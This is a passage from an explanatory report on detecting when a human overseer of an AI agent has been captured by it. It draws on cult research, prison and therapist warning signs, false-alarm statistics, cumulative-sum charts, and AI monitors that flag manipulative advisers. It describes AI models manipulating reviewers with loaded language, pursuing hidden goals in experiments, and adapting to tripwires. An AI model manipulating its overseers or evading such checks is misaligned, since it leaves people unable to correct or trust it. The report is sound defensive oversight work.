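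### Which borrowed words matter

The 18 terms the reviewer shares with the model vary in how worrying they are. Some are technical names, such as "replication lag" for the delay before a copy of a database catches up. Others are style words, such as "robust". A few express a judgement, as when she calls a safety rule "friction" or a deletion "routine hygiene".

| Kind of term | Reviewer, June | Someone on another team, June |
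|---|---|---|
| Technical name | 9 | 7 |
| Style word | 5 | 3 |
| Term that carries a judgement | 4 | 0 |

Only the judgement terms are worth a tripwire. Once she routinely calls the rule "friction", every proposal to weaken it sounds like an improvement, without anyone having to argue for it. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton called a related practice in indoctrination "loading the language". Technical names are useful whether or not a request is safe, and a tripwire that discouraged them would make her reports less clear. Style words come from so many other sources, and have so little to do with any decision, that counting them would mostly produce false alarms.

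The colleague can test a suspect term by replacing it with a neutral description. "Approve, because this removes friction" becomes "Approve, because this removes the approval step", which gives no reason. If she had written that the step duplicates a check the storage team already makes, that reason would remain after the replacement. He should also ignore terms that she only quotes or disputes, as in "the model calls this rule friction, but it stopped two bad deletions in March".

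A suitable sign would be an approval whose stated reason depends on a judgement term that the model used first. The response should be mild, because the term may be fair and little evidence links borrowed words to changed minds. The colleague could rewrite the request in neutral language and pass it to a second reviewer who has not seen the original. He could also record when each term appears and compare the dates with her results on seeded test items. If she starts to miss more unsafe requests in the months after the terms appear, the sign is worth keeping, and the record would be the first direct evidence on whether the two are linked.

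## Warning-sign lists from cult research and from professions at risk of manipulation

Loaded language is on a list of signs that people have used for sixty years to recognise indoctrination. Therapists and prison trainers have drawn up their own lists. A reviewer choosing her warning signs could borrow from any of these, but hardly anyone has tested whether the signs work.

### Lifton's eight features

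In 1954 and 1955 Robert Lifton interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong about "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme for remaking people's beliefs. Twenty-five were Westerners, mostly just out of Chinese prisons, and fifteen were Chinese intellectuals who had gone through the programme in universities or "revolutionary colleges". He spent 15 to 20 hours with a typical Westerner. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) draws on these interviews to set out eight features by which to judge any environment.

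| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members read, hear and say |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and serve a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | Everything is either good or evil, and members must keep purging the evil |
| Cult of confession | Members must expose their faults and private thoughts |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond question and supposedly scientific |
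| Loading the language | Stock phrases close off discussion |
| Doctrine over person | When experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who deserves to exist, or at least to count |

An example of loaded language is "bourgeois mentality", which Chinese officials used to dismiss anything from a wish for self-expression to an interest in other ideas. Lifton called such a phrase a "thought-terminating cliché".

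Lifton drew the features from what people told him, and did not score a range of institutions to see whether the list distinguishes thought reform from, say, a strict boarding school. He acknowledged that every organisation has some loaded language, so the difference is one of degree, but he gave no way to measure it. His Western subjects had also spent years in prison under threat, unlike a reviewer of AI, who goes home every evening.

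Another limitation of Lifton's list of eight features, for an overseer, is that it describes a person's surroundings rather than whether the person has been persuaded. Someone can live among all eight and remain unconvinced. Lifton found that some people used the expected clichés in public while privately looking for better words.

### Hassan's BITE model

Steven Hassan joined the Unification Church, a religion founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, when he was 19. He left in 1976, after several days with former members whom his family had brought in to "deprogram" him. Learning about Lifton's features helped him decide to leave. In 1988 he published his own list, the BITE model, which sorts a group's methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. He took three of the categories from a psychological theory about how people reconcile conflicting beliefs and actions.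 He added the information category himself, drawing its items from his own experience and years of interviews with former members.

Hassan (2020), in *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, tested the list statistically, which he said nobody had done for any earlier model of thought reform. He asked 1,044 people how often 132 statements had been true of their group, from "never" to "always". The answers were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.98 out of 1. A single factor, which he named authoritarian control, accounted for 35% of the variation. The statements most closely tied to this factor included one about the group having an "us vs. them" policy and one about members seeing critical questions as rebellious.

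The word "validated" overstates these results. People who reported one kind of control tended to report the others, which could happen because the methods go together or because unhappy former members agree with most criticisms of their old group. About 83% of the participants were former members of what they considered a high-control group, and Hassan had found many of them through his own websites and online forums for ex-members. His two research questions concerned the structure and consistency of the answers, not whether a high score distinguishes a controlling group from an ordinary one, let alone a captured person from an independent one. Most participants had also grown up in their group, so they had no earlier views to compare with the group's.

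### Who joins and who stays

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tracked over 1,000 people who signed up for the Unification Church's live-in workshops in and around London in 1979. Barker (2011) reports in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (1984), Sexton's review of her book on the research, reports that about 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

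Unlike Lifton and Hassan, Barker studied people who had faced the same pressure and walked away, and she also surveyed a control group. Members did not seem especially suggestible, and she concluded that joining was much closer to a rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing. The choice was not always informed, however. According to Sexton, 18% of American members said they had not realised which church they were joining until afterwards.

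Her critics reply that 4% is a lot. Only about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and those people went back to their jobs and families. The comparison is rough, because people who give up a weekend for a workshop are already interested. But both sides can agree that strong pressure converts a small minority of people. The reviewer's warning signs therefore need to include some in her own conduct, because signs that describe only what the model does, such as praising her or repeating its case, will appear for every reviewer who uses it, including those it has not influenced.

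### What prompts people to leave

Stuart Wright, another sociologist, interviewed 45 people who had left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God without anyone intervening, and compared them with 45 who had stayed. He found that common triggers for leaving included spending time away from the group, forming a close relationship that competed with it, and seeing that the promised transformation of the world was not happening or that the leaders did not live by their own teaching.

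In each case the person encountered something the group did not control. Hassan's survey is consistent with this. About 40% of his participants said they left because life as a member disillusioned them, and 28% because of information they found on the internet. Fewer than 2% credited counselling. The internet figure is probably too high, since he recruited online.

*Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) helps to explain why people may need such a jolt. It examines Heaven's Gate, an American group in which 38 followers and their leader killed themselves in 1997, believing that a spaceship would collect them. Janja Lalich drew on interviews with former members and relatives, and on the group's own writings and recordings. The leaders had rules for almost everything, including the exact diameter of a breakfast pancake, but they led mainly by indirect means. They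 explained what they thought, told followers to decide for themselves, and made clear which answer they preferred. Members did make choices, but in a "self-sealing system", where every event seemed to confirm the doctrine and members had no meaningful check on reality. Lalich calls this *bounded choice*. In the end, members could not imagine a life outside the group.

Heaven's Gate is an extreme case, and Lalich studied it knowing how it ended. A weaker form of bounded choice could still affect the reviewer. She can refuse any request, but if the model describes the options, estimates the risks and later reports that the deletion went well, she may make these decisions every week without ever finding out that she was wrong.

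### The dispute over this evidence

Nearly all of these accounts are retrospective, so they are open to the bias that Wolfe and Williams found in students' memories of their own beliefs. A former member who now thinks the group was a fraud may recall doubts she did not have at the time, or forget how attractive the group once seemed.

How people left a cult may also affect how they describe it. In the 1970s and 1980s, some families paid deprogrammers to abduct their adult children and argue with them until they gave up the group. Several sociologists found that former members with more exposure to deprogrammers and anti-cult organisations described their old groups more harshly, and suspected that these people had learned a script. But the people with the worst experiences may have been the ones who sought such help, and the correlation does not show which explanation is right.

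Wright's interviews show how hard it is to avoid interpretation. He stressed that his subjects almost never spoke of brainwashing. The psychologist Arthur Dole (1991), in a *Book Review* of Wright's *Leaving Cults*, pointed out that people who had never met an exit counsellor were unlikely to use a counsellor's vocabulary. He also objected that Wright had found leavers through campus advertisements and personal contacts, and had let the three groups supply the members. Dole admitted that he was being selective, but he quoted passages from the same interviews that sound very much like mind control, including one from a person who had learned that anyone who left was "spiritually dead".

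The dispute is partly about law and religious freedom. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins argues that by saying a group coerces its members, critics can set aside its claim to religious liberty, because coerced faith is not free. The argument then shifts from what the group believes to how it recruits. Even Lifton, whose work the critics cite most, doubted that "brainwashing" was a useful word and rejected the popular idea of an irresistible method of mind control.

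The reviewer's colleague does not have to decide whether the AI overpowered the reviewer or the reviewer chose badly, because a log of what she checked and approved will look the same either way. This is one advantage of warning signs based on conduct over those that require a theory of what happened in someone's head.

### Whether knowing the signs protects anyone

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether people who are taught one of these lists are later less likely to be drawn into a controlling group. The limited evidence available concerns people already in such groups. Hassan credits the features Lifton listed with helping him leave, and in a 1989 preface Lifton writes that deprogrammers were using his chapter on these features with cult recruits. He had also heard that cult leaders were studying the chapter, apparently to show that their groups did not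 fit the description.

A list that helps someone make sense of an experience afterwards may do little to prevent it. Hassan also had former members in the room, his family around him and several days away from the group, so we can't tell how much the list contributed. The closest experimental evidence is still the chatbot trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, which was too small to show whether studying beforehand helps.

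### Therapists and prison staff

Some professions have warning-sign lists for people doing a job, whose position is closer to the reviewer's than that of someone joining a religion. Psychotherapists spend many private hours with people who depend on them, and a few drift into friendships, business deals or sexual relationships with patients. In 1990 the psychiatrists Richard Epstein and Robert Simon published the Exploitation Index, a 32-item questionnaire intended as an early warning. Therapists rate how often they do things such as accept gifts, confide personal problems to a patient, or make exceptions to the usual treatment out of pity.

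The wording of the items is more useful to the reviewer than their subject. They describe small acts that come before serious harm and that a person can report without first accepting an ugly description of themselves. For example, a therapist who would deny exploiting anyone can still admit to letting one patient's session run over every week.

In 1992 Epstein, Simon and a colleague reported on 532 psychiatrists who had completed the index. About 43% said at least one question had alerted them to a possible problem in their work, and 29% said they intended to change something. These were self-reports, and the survey did not establish whether the psychiatrists changed anything or whether high scorers later harmed patients. Therapists in serious trouble may also be the least likely to answer honestly, or at all. Unless a supervisor also sees the answers, the index depends on the judgement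 of the person it is meant to check.

Prison staff face people who have years to study them and a strong motive to win them over. A well-known training book, *Games Criminals Play* by Bud Allen and Diana Bosta (1981), describes a typical "set-up". Prisoners look for an employee who bends small rules and test him with a harmless request. They sympathise with his complaints about management, so that he begins to see them as being on his side against it. Each favour he grants makes the next easier to ask for, until the prisoners can threaten to report the earlier favours.

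The escape of two murderers from New York's Clinton prison in 2015 followed much of this pattern. An officer, Gene Palmer, had accepted paintings from one of them and done him favours in return. He then made a small exception, which probably seemed kind to him, and carried in a package of frozen meat without putting it through the metal detector. Joyce Mitchell, who supervised the prison tailor shop and had become close to both men, had hidden hacksaw blades in the meat. Palmer said he had not known about the blades.

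Prison services in several countries warn new staff about this conditioning, but there appears to be no controlled study of whether the warnings reduce it. The stages come from practitioners' experience and from cases that ended badly. Plenty of officers must have done a prisoner a small favour with no consequences, and nobody has counted them, so a single favour is weak evidence of conditioning. Repeated favours for the same prisoner are stronger evidence, particularly if the officer does not mention them to colleagues.

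### When friends notice first

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, often informally calling this "AI psychosis". Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere examined 17 reported cases. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the people typically believed they had discovered a hidden truth about reality, the AI was conscious or divine, or they and the AI were in love. The lead researcher, psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, described the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one". It was unclear whether chatbots cause new illness or change the form of illness that would have appeared anyway.

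Anthony Tan, a technology founder, had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions. In autumn 2024 he began working with ChatGPT on a moral theory meant to make advanced AI safe. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan recalls that talking to it for one to two hours a day left him feeling brilliant, chosen and eventually essential to human survival. By December he believed that he was living in a simulation and that intelligence agencies were watching him. After he sent friends paranoid messages, his roommate and another friend persuaded him to go to hospital.

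Tan's expertise did not protect him. He knew about a teenager's suicide after heavy use of a companion chatbot, but thought his own use was different because it was intellectual. He also lists other causes, namely very little sleep, upcoming exams, cannabis and an earlier, milder breakdown. One case with so many causes cannot show how much the chatbot contributed, though Tan points out that his delusions were about the subjects he had discussed with it.

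His friends noticed before he did, but still late. He had told some of them about the project, and they had been supportive, but they couldn't react to the details because he wanted to perfect the ideas before sharing them.

404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a second case. A man it calls Michael asked online for a second opinion on some computer code. His friend David tried it and found that it either failed to run or did nothing. Michael then sent him thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations and said he had found a critical flaw in physics. David said it was like talking to "a cult member". His first clue came from running the code himself, before he knew anything about the theory.

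These stories come from survivors or from friends who spoke to a reporter. They are less likely to include cases that nobody noticed or cases in which worried friends were wrong. Capture is also much milder than psychosis. A badly captured reviewer could still sleep well, meet her friends and do the rest of her job competently, so her friends would have nothing to notice. Only someone who sees her decisions could notice the capture, which is one reason to give a colleague the task of watching for it.

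### Signs that recur

Several signs appear in more than one of these fields, although different people compiled the lists, partly from different kinds of evidence. The lists are not fully independent, because Hassan learned from Lifton.

| Sign | Where it appears | How it would look in the reviewer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Groups that hide information from outsiders; Tan's unfinished theory | She leaves the model's arguments out of her reports, or discusses requests with it outside the logged channel |
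| Isolation from critics | Lifton's milieu control; Lalich's self-sealing system | She stops calling the storage engineers and asks the model to confirm its own claims |
| Special exceptions | The Exploitation Index; prison set-ups | She approves a deletion without the usual restore test, "just this once" |
| Critics become the problem | "Us vs. them" in Hassan's survey; prisoners who side with an officer against management | She describes a colleague who refuses similar requests as rigid, without answering his reasons |
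| Feeling chosen | Groups that call their members an elite; Tan's mission | She says that nobody else understands how the agent thinks |

Special exceptions are the easiest of these to turn into a tripwire, because a company's rules are already in writing and the log records when she waived one. Suppose she approved 2 of 40 deletions without a restore test in January and 9 of 40 in June. Her colleague can count those without judging her state of mind. Calls to people outside the chat are almost as easy to count. Secrecy is harder to track, since her reports will omit whatever she hides, but he can compare them with the model's transcripts. A feeling of being chosen may come up only in conversation, and it would be unwise to suspend anyone's powers over a casual remark.

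All of the signs have innocent explanations. She may call the engineers less often because they have published the answers to her usual questions, and the colleague she finds rigid may be rigid. Nine waived tests might mean only that the test has become pointless. In that case she can ask the company to drop the rule for every request, and engineers who haven't spent six months talking to the model can judge her reasons.

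## Setting the threshold: false alarms and a system that adapts

Any sign the reviewer chooses will sometimes appear when nothing is wrong. If capture is rare, even a fairly good sign will produce mostly false alarms, so she and her company need to estimate how many to expect before deciding what an alarm should trigger.

### How often an alarm is real

The answer depends on the sign's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate and the *base rate*, which is how common capture is among the weeks being checked. Bayes' rule combines them:

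chance that an alarm is real = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a company checks about 20 reviewers every week for a year, for a total of 1,000 reviewer-weeks, and the reviewer is captured in 20 of them. A sign with 70% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate will appear in 14 of the 20 captured weeks and in 98 of the 980 normal ones. Only one alarm in eight is real, and each reviewer has about five false alarms a year on average. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how common capture is or how well any sign detects it.

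The base rate matters most. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. A lie detector set to catch 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, even if it were more accurate than real polygraphs. A less accurate test with a more lenient threshold might catch only half of the guilty. If half of the people tested were guilty, 81% of those who failed that test would be guilty, but if only one in 1,000 was guilty, the share would fall to 0.4%.

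A company can therefore make a tripwire more useful by concentrating on overseers who are more likely to be captured, such as those who have questioned the same model for months. It first needs some idea of the base rate of capture, but no count of captured overseers exists. For spies, the National Research Council suggests starting from the 139 known cases between 1940 and 1994 and adding an estimate for those that never became public.

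### Why two signs are rarely independent

The company could reduce false alarms by requiring two signs before raising an alarm. If the two signs were equally reliable and independent, both would appear in 49% of captured weeks and 1% of normal ones. The company would then get about 10 real alarms and 10 false ones, which is four fewer real alarms and 88 fewer false ones than with a single sign.

| Captured weeks per 1,000 | Chance that an alarm is real, one sign | Chance with two independent signs |
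|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 9% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 64% | 92% |

Two signs are independent here if seeing one does not make the other more likely in a normal week, and the same is true in a captured week. Real signs rarely meet this condition, because one innocent cause can produce both. In a week with forty requests and a deadline, the reviewer will spend less time on each decision and call the storage engineers less often.

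*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives data from patients who took the same bowel-cancer test twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the results had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did, a correlation of 0.48. If the reviewer's two signs were that strongly correlated in both normal and captured weeks, the company would get about 12 real alarms and 52 false ones.

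Repeated results from one test on a patient are probably more correlated than two different signs would be. But the same problem arises if the colleague waits for one sign to appear several weeks in a row. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that repeating a weak test eventually gives a clear answer only if the repeats are independent given the true state. If the reviewer is calling the engineers less because they have published the answers to her questions, four weeks of few calls are hardly more suspicious than one. The colleague should pair signs with different innocent causes, such as missed test items and waived safety rules, and check in the January records how often they coincide.

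### A threshold for seeded test items

Seeded test items, the planted requests with known right answers, make a threshold easier to calculate. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 90% of unsafe items but only 60% once captured, and her colleague plants ten unsafe items a week. If each item is an independent trial, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each score. The last two columns apply those chances to the same 20 captured and 980 normal weeks.

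| Alarm if she catches | Normal weeks with an alarm | Captured weeks with an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 26% | 95% | 19 | 259 |
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 83% | 17 | 69 |
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 62% | 12 | 13 |
| 5 or fewer | 0.2% | 37% | 7 | 2 |

Which row is best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula from signal detection theory. Adapted to the reviewer, it recommends an alarm when

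(chance of her score if captured) / (chance of her score if normal) ≥ (odds that the week is normal) × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a missed capture)

A score of seven is 3.75 times as likely in a captured week as in a normal one, and the odds that a week is normal are 49 to 1. Dividing 49 by 3.75 gives about 13, so an alarm at seven is worthwhile only if missing a captured week is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm, with each error compared to handling the same week correctly. That seems likely if an alarm means a second reviewer looks at a few requests, and less likely if it means the overseer loses her powers for two weeks.

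A second batch of items can remove most of the false alarms. If the colleague plants ten more items after a score of seven or fewer, and acts only if she again catches seven or fewer, about 14 real alarms and 5 false ones remain. This again assumes that the results are independent, so he should wait until a bad cold or a deadline has passed before retesting her. The National Research Council recommends the same approach to polygraphs, using a positive result only "as a trigger for further testing and investigation".

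Planting ten unsafe items a week would be feasible when a monitor sees hundreds of records, but excessive when a reviewer has forty requests. The reviewer's colleague could plant two a week and pool the results over five weeks, which gives the same error rates but delays the alarm.

### The cumulative-sum chart for slow drift

A weekly threshold can miss slow drift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviewing period, the overall approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers left fewer comments on the code, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Reviews also came back more slowly, possibly because requests waited longer in a queue, so a tripwire for fast approvals might have missed the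 change.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become habituated, but they did not measure the code's quality directly and can't rule out that it improved. Seeded items avoid this ambiguity because their right answers are known.

The *cumulative-sum chart*, which the statistician Ewan Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting manufactured goods, detects small, persistent changes by adding them up:

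Sₜ = the larger of 0 and (Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

| Symbol | Meaning for the reviewer | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| xₜ | Unsafe test items she missed in week t, out of ten | Normally about 1 |
| k | The allowance subtracted each week, halfway between the normal number of misses and the number worth detecting | 1.5 |
| Sₜ | The running total of misses beyond the allowance, at the end of week t | Starts at 0 |
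| h | The limit that triggers an alarm | 4 |

Suppose she starts to miss two items every week. No single week looks alarming, because a normal reviewer often catches eight out of ten. But the total rises by half a point a week and reaches 4.5 in the ninth week, which triggers the alarm. In a week with one miss or none, the total falls, though never below zero. Without that floor, months of good results could push the total low enough to hide a later decline.

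With these settings, the chart would take an average of about nine weeks to detect a fall in her catch rate from 90% to 80%, and it would give a false alarm about once in 280 normal weeks. A weekly alarm at six or fewer catches would detect the fall about as quickly, but would give a false alarm every 78 weeks. However, the chart depends on an accurate baseline. If capture had already begun when the colleague measured her normal catch rate, he would treat captured performance as normal.

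An alarm from the chart can also lead to closer observation before anyone takes stronger action. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure in which a cumulative-sum alarm triggers data collection at the fastest possible rate until the alarm clears or someone stops the process. After an alarm, the colleague could similarly plant a month's worth of items in a few days.

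### Who should choose the threshold

Arithmetic can show the drawbacks of each threshold, but someone has to decide which drawbacks to accept. The National Research Council considered this a value judgement for elected officials or their appointees, because reasonable people disagree about how much staff morale matters compared with a slightly better chance of catching a spy.

People also disagree about risk itself. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and judge 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of the actions safe, and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Human reviewers may differ more or less than these simulated ones, but a company cannot assume that everyone shares its idea of a serious miss.

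The person who sets the threshold should be a manager who will answer for any damage from a bad approval and who does not benefit from fast approvals. The reviewer should help choose the warning signs, since she may know what her own lapses look like, much as some psychiatric patients list their own early signs of relapse. She should not set the threshold alone, because she bears most of the burden of false alarms and so has a reason to make them rare. The manager should set it in advance and record the reasons, so that nobody can relax it after an inconvenient alarm.

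A lenient threshold can lead people to trust a pass too much. The National Research Council found that several American agencies seemed to set their polygraph thresholds so that few people failed, while many officials believed that anyone who passed was "cleared". In the first example above, a week without an alarm lowers the chance of capture only from 2% to 0.7%. Most of the reassurance comes from the low base rate, which applied before the company checked anything.

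### What frequent false alarms do to people

Alarm designers usually fear a miss more than a false alarm, so they set thresholds low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the result as the "cry wolf phenomenon", in which people respond to alarms more slowly or less often because most are false.

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 13% in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward required any action. The researchers estimated how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms.

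| Needless alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, either of which could explain part of the pattern. In a later study led by Christopher Bonafide, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others, as HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports. They apparently judged which alarms mattered rather than ignoring them all. Bonafide and colleagues suggested that long-term exposure to needless alarms might matter more than exposure in the previous few hours.

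Repetition may be a bigger problem than how long an alarm has been in use. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than a million computer reminders sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But their responses to six new reminders did not decline over the following months. If the same holds for tripwires, the colleague should combine repeated alarms with the same cause into one, but need not keep changing the signs for novelty.

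Other evidence is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and describes earlier studies in which more false alarms did not reduce compliance. A weekly alarm about a reviewer is also far less intrusive than eighty beeps in two hours. It is more likely that, after seven false alarms, the colleague will explain away the eighth without looking at the log.

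False alarms also harm the people who are wrongly suspected. The National Research Council reports that unresolved polygraph results at one point left several hundred CIA officers effectively suspended, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". This is another reason to make the first response a retest or a second opinion.

Alarms about the reviewer add to the approval requests she already gets from the agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have identified *approval fatigue*, in which people approve such requests without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. More dangerous actions got through when the system sent her every action than when it sent about two-thirds of them. This result follows from the assumption that she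 tires, and no human trial has measured what share is best to send. If the result holds for people, a company that responds to every alarm by giving the reviewer more to approve could make her less reliable.

### When the signs become known

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. If the reviewer knows that approvals under two minutes count against her, she may leave each request open for three. She may do this without meaning to cheat, if she has come to think of three minutes as the proper length of a review.

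An AI system can adapt without any plan to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes one such feedback loop as a risk, not a measured effect. Suppose tired reviewers readily approve requests with confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers treat those approvals as evidence of success when they train the system. Training will then favour such summaries, which make careless approval easier and so produce more of the same training data.

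Signs based on outcomes should remain more reliable than signs based on how the reviewer or the model behaves. The reviewer can change how long she takes or which words she uses without judging any better, and a model can stop using the word "friction" and still argue against the same rule. But as long as some of the test items are safe, she can keep her score high only by judging the items correctly, which is what the company wants.

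Outcome signs can be slow, because damage from a bad approval may take months to appear, or never appear. Signs of manner are still useful for deciding where to look. The company should keep both kinds of data out of the agent's reach and its training, so that the model does not learn to avoid triggering the tripwire.

### Secret and open tripwires

Keeping a test secret helps prevent the AI from adapting to it, but conflicts with the purpose of a precommitment, because the reviewer cannot bind herself in advance to a rule she hasn't seen. A manager who dislikes her refusals could also abuse the secrecy by lowering the threshold until she fails. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate their performance.

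The hospital study suggests a compromise. The nurses had consented in writing and knew they were being filmed to study needless alarms, but they didn't know exactly what the researchers would measure. Four of the 36 said afterwards that they had responded faster because of the cameras, so even partial knowledge changed some people's behaviour.

| The reviewer knows in advance | Her colleague keeps secret until afterwards |
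|---|---|
| That he plants test items, and roughly how many | Which requests are tests |
| What kinds of record he examines, and why | Which weeks he examines closely |
| What happens after an alarm, and how she can object | The details of any retest |
| Who can see the results, and that they do not affect her pay | Nothing |

Whether to tell the reviewer the threshold itself is harder to decide. The National Research Council thought that some ambiguity about a polygraph's threshold might strengthen its deterrent effect, but found little research on deterrence. That argument is weaker for capture, since the reviewer is not planning an offence. Publishing the threshold for test items does little harm, because knowing that she must catch eight out of ten does not help her find them, but publishing one for decision times would tell her exactly how long to wait. To keep such a number secret,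 the company could get her agreement to the general rule and leave a dated copy of the number with someone outside the team, who would show it to her after any alarm.

Random checks need less secrecy. The company could announce that a second reviewer will re-examine one approval in 20, chosen by a random-number generator after the first reviewer has decided. The first reviewer would know the rule but couldn't tell which approvals to take more care over. If she approved 20 unsafe requests, the second reviewer would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them.

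## Having someone else watch

Whatever threshold the company sets, someone has to look for the signs. The reviewer could do it herself, or leave it to her colleague or to a second AI model that reads her conversations with the first.

### Why an outsider might see more

People see bias more readily in others than in themselves. *Bias in bias recognition* describes this for bias toward existing beliefs, and *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* found it in children as young as seven. The second paper attributes it to an *introspection illusion*, in which people look for bias by reviewing their own reasoning and find none, because bias often works below awareness. If the reviewer asks herself whether the model has worn her down, she will probably remember a sensible reason for each approval. Her colleague can't observe her thoughts, so he has to judge by what she did.

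But someone who is quick to suspect others may be wrong about them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested people who judged debates. In some debates, the researchers used a known bias to favour one side, for example by making its case wordier. Judges reported bias in 49% to 61% of these debates, but also in 49% of the unmanipulated ones. Those who identified the favoured side sided with it less often, but their verdicts were no more accurate. The judges were also the debaters' audience, so they were only partly outsiders. Still, reading an argument closely did little to help them tell whether it was manipulative.

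Access to the evidence seems to help. In preliminary tests reported in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), AI judges were generally good at detecting manipulation about factual questions when they could read the source documents, but failed when they could not. The reviewer's colleague should therefore have the database records and the engineers' tickets as well as the transcript.

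### A second model that warns the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI watchers. The paper's "warden" is a second model that follows a conversation as it happens. After each message from the first model, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note that explains what looks wrong and suggests one thing to do. The warden cannot block anything, so the user still makes the decision.

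In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser had a hidden goal in two of them and was honest in the other two. The manipulative adviser got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

| Decision | What the manipulative adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | What the warden did when the adviser was honest |
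|---|---|---|---|
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points | Made users less willing to grant justified access, though most offered specific files instead |
| Investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Encouraged some users to avoid the worst case at the expense of their likely return |
| Board presentation | A bold strategy that would probably pay less | 38 points | Steered more users to the better option |
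| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not significant) | Often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering |

The file-access task is closest to the reviewer's work. A coding agent helping to build a website requested full access to the user's home folder, and the warden pointed out that the work did not require it. But the warden also objected when an honest agent asked to read the website's own folder.

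Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, named the kind of pressure in the latest message, and from then on tagged every manipulative reply. Users who opened a tagged reply saw the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them, and the chatbot's hidden aim.

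On a 100-point scale, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, so their confidence didn't show who had been influenced. People using DISARM argued with the chatbot's claims in 28% of their messages, and challenged its motives or told it to stop manipulating them in fewer than 5%.

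This result shows the effect of accurate labels, which a real watcher would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it would use and why, and DISARM displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues had also asked a model to find the tactics from the text alone. Its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, scoring at most 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49, which suggests that a colleague who reads transcripts and marks the manipulative lines may not do so reliably. The warden is a better guide to practice because it saw only the conversation.

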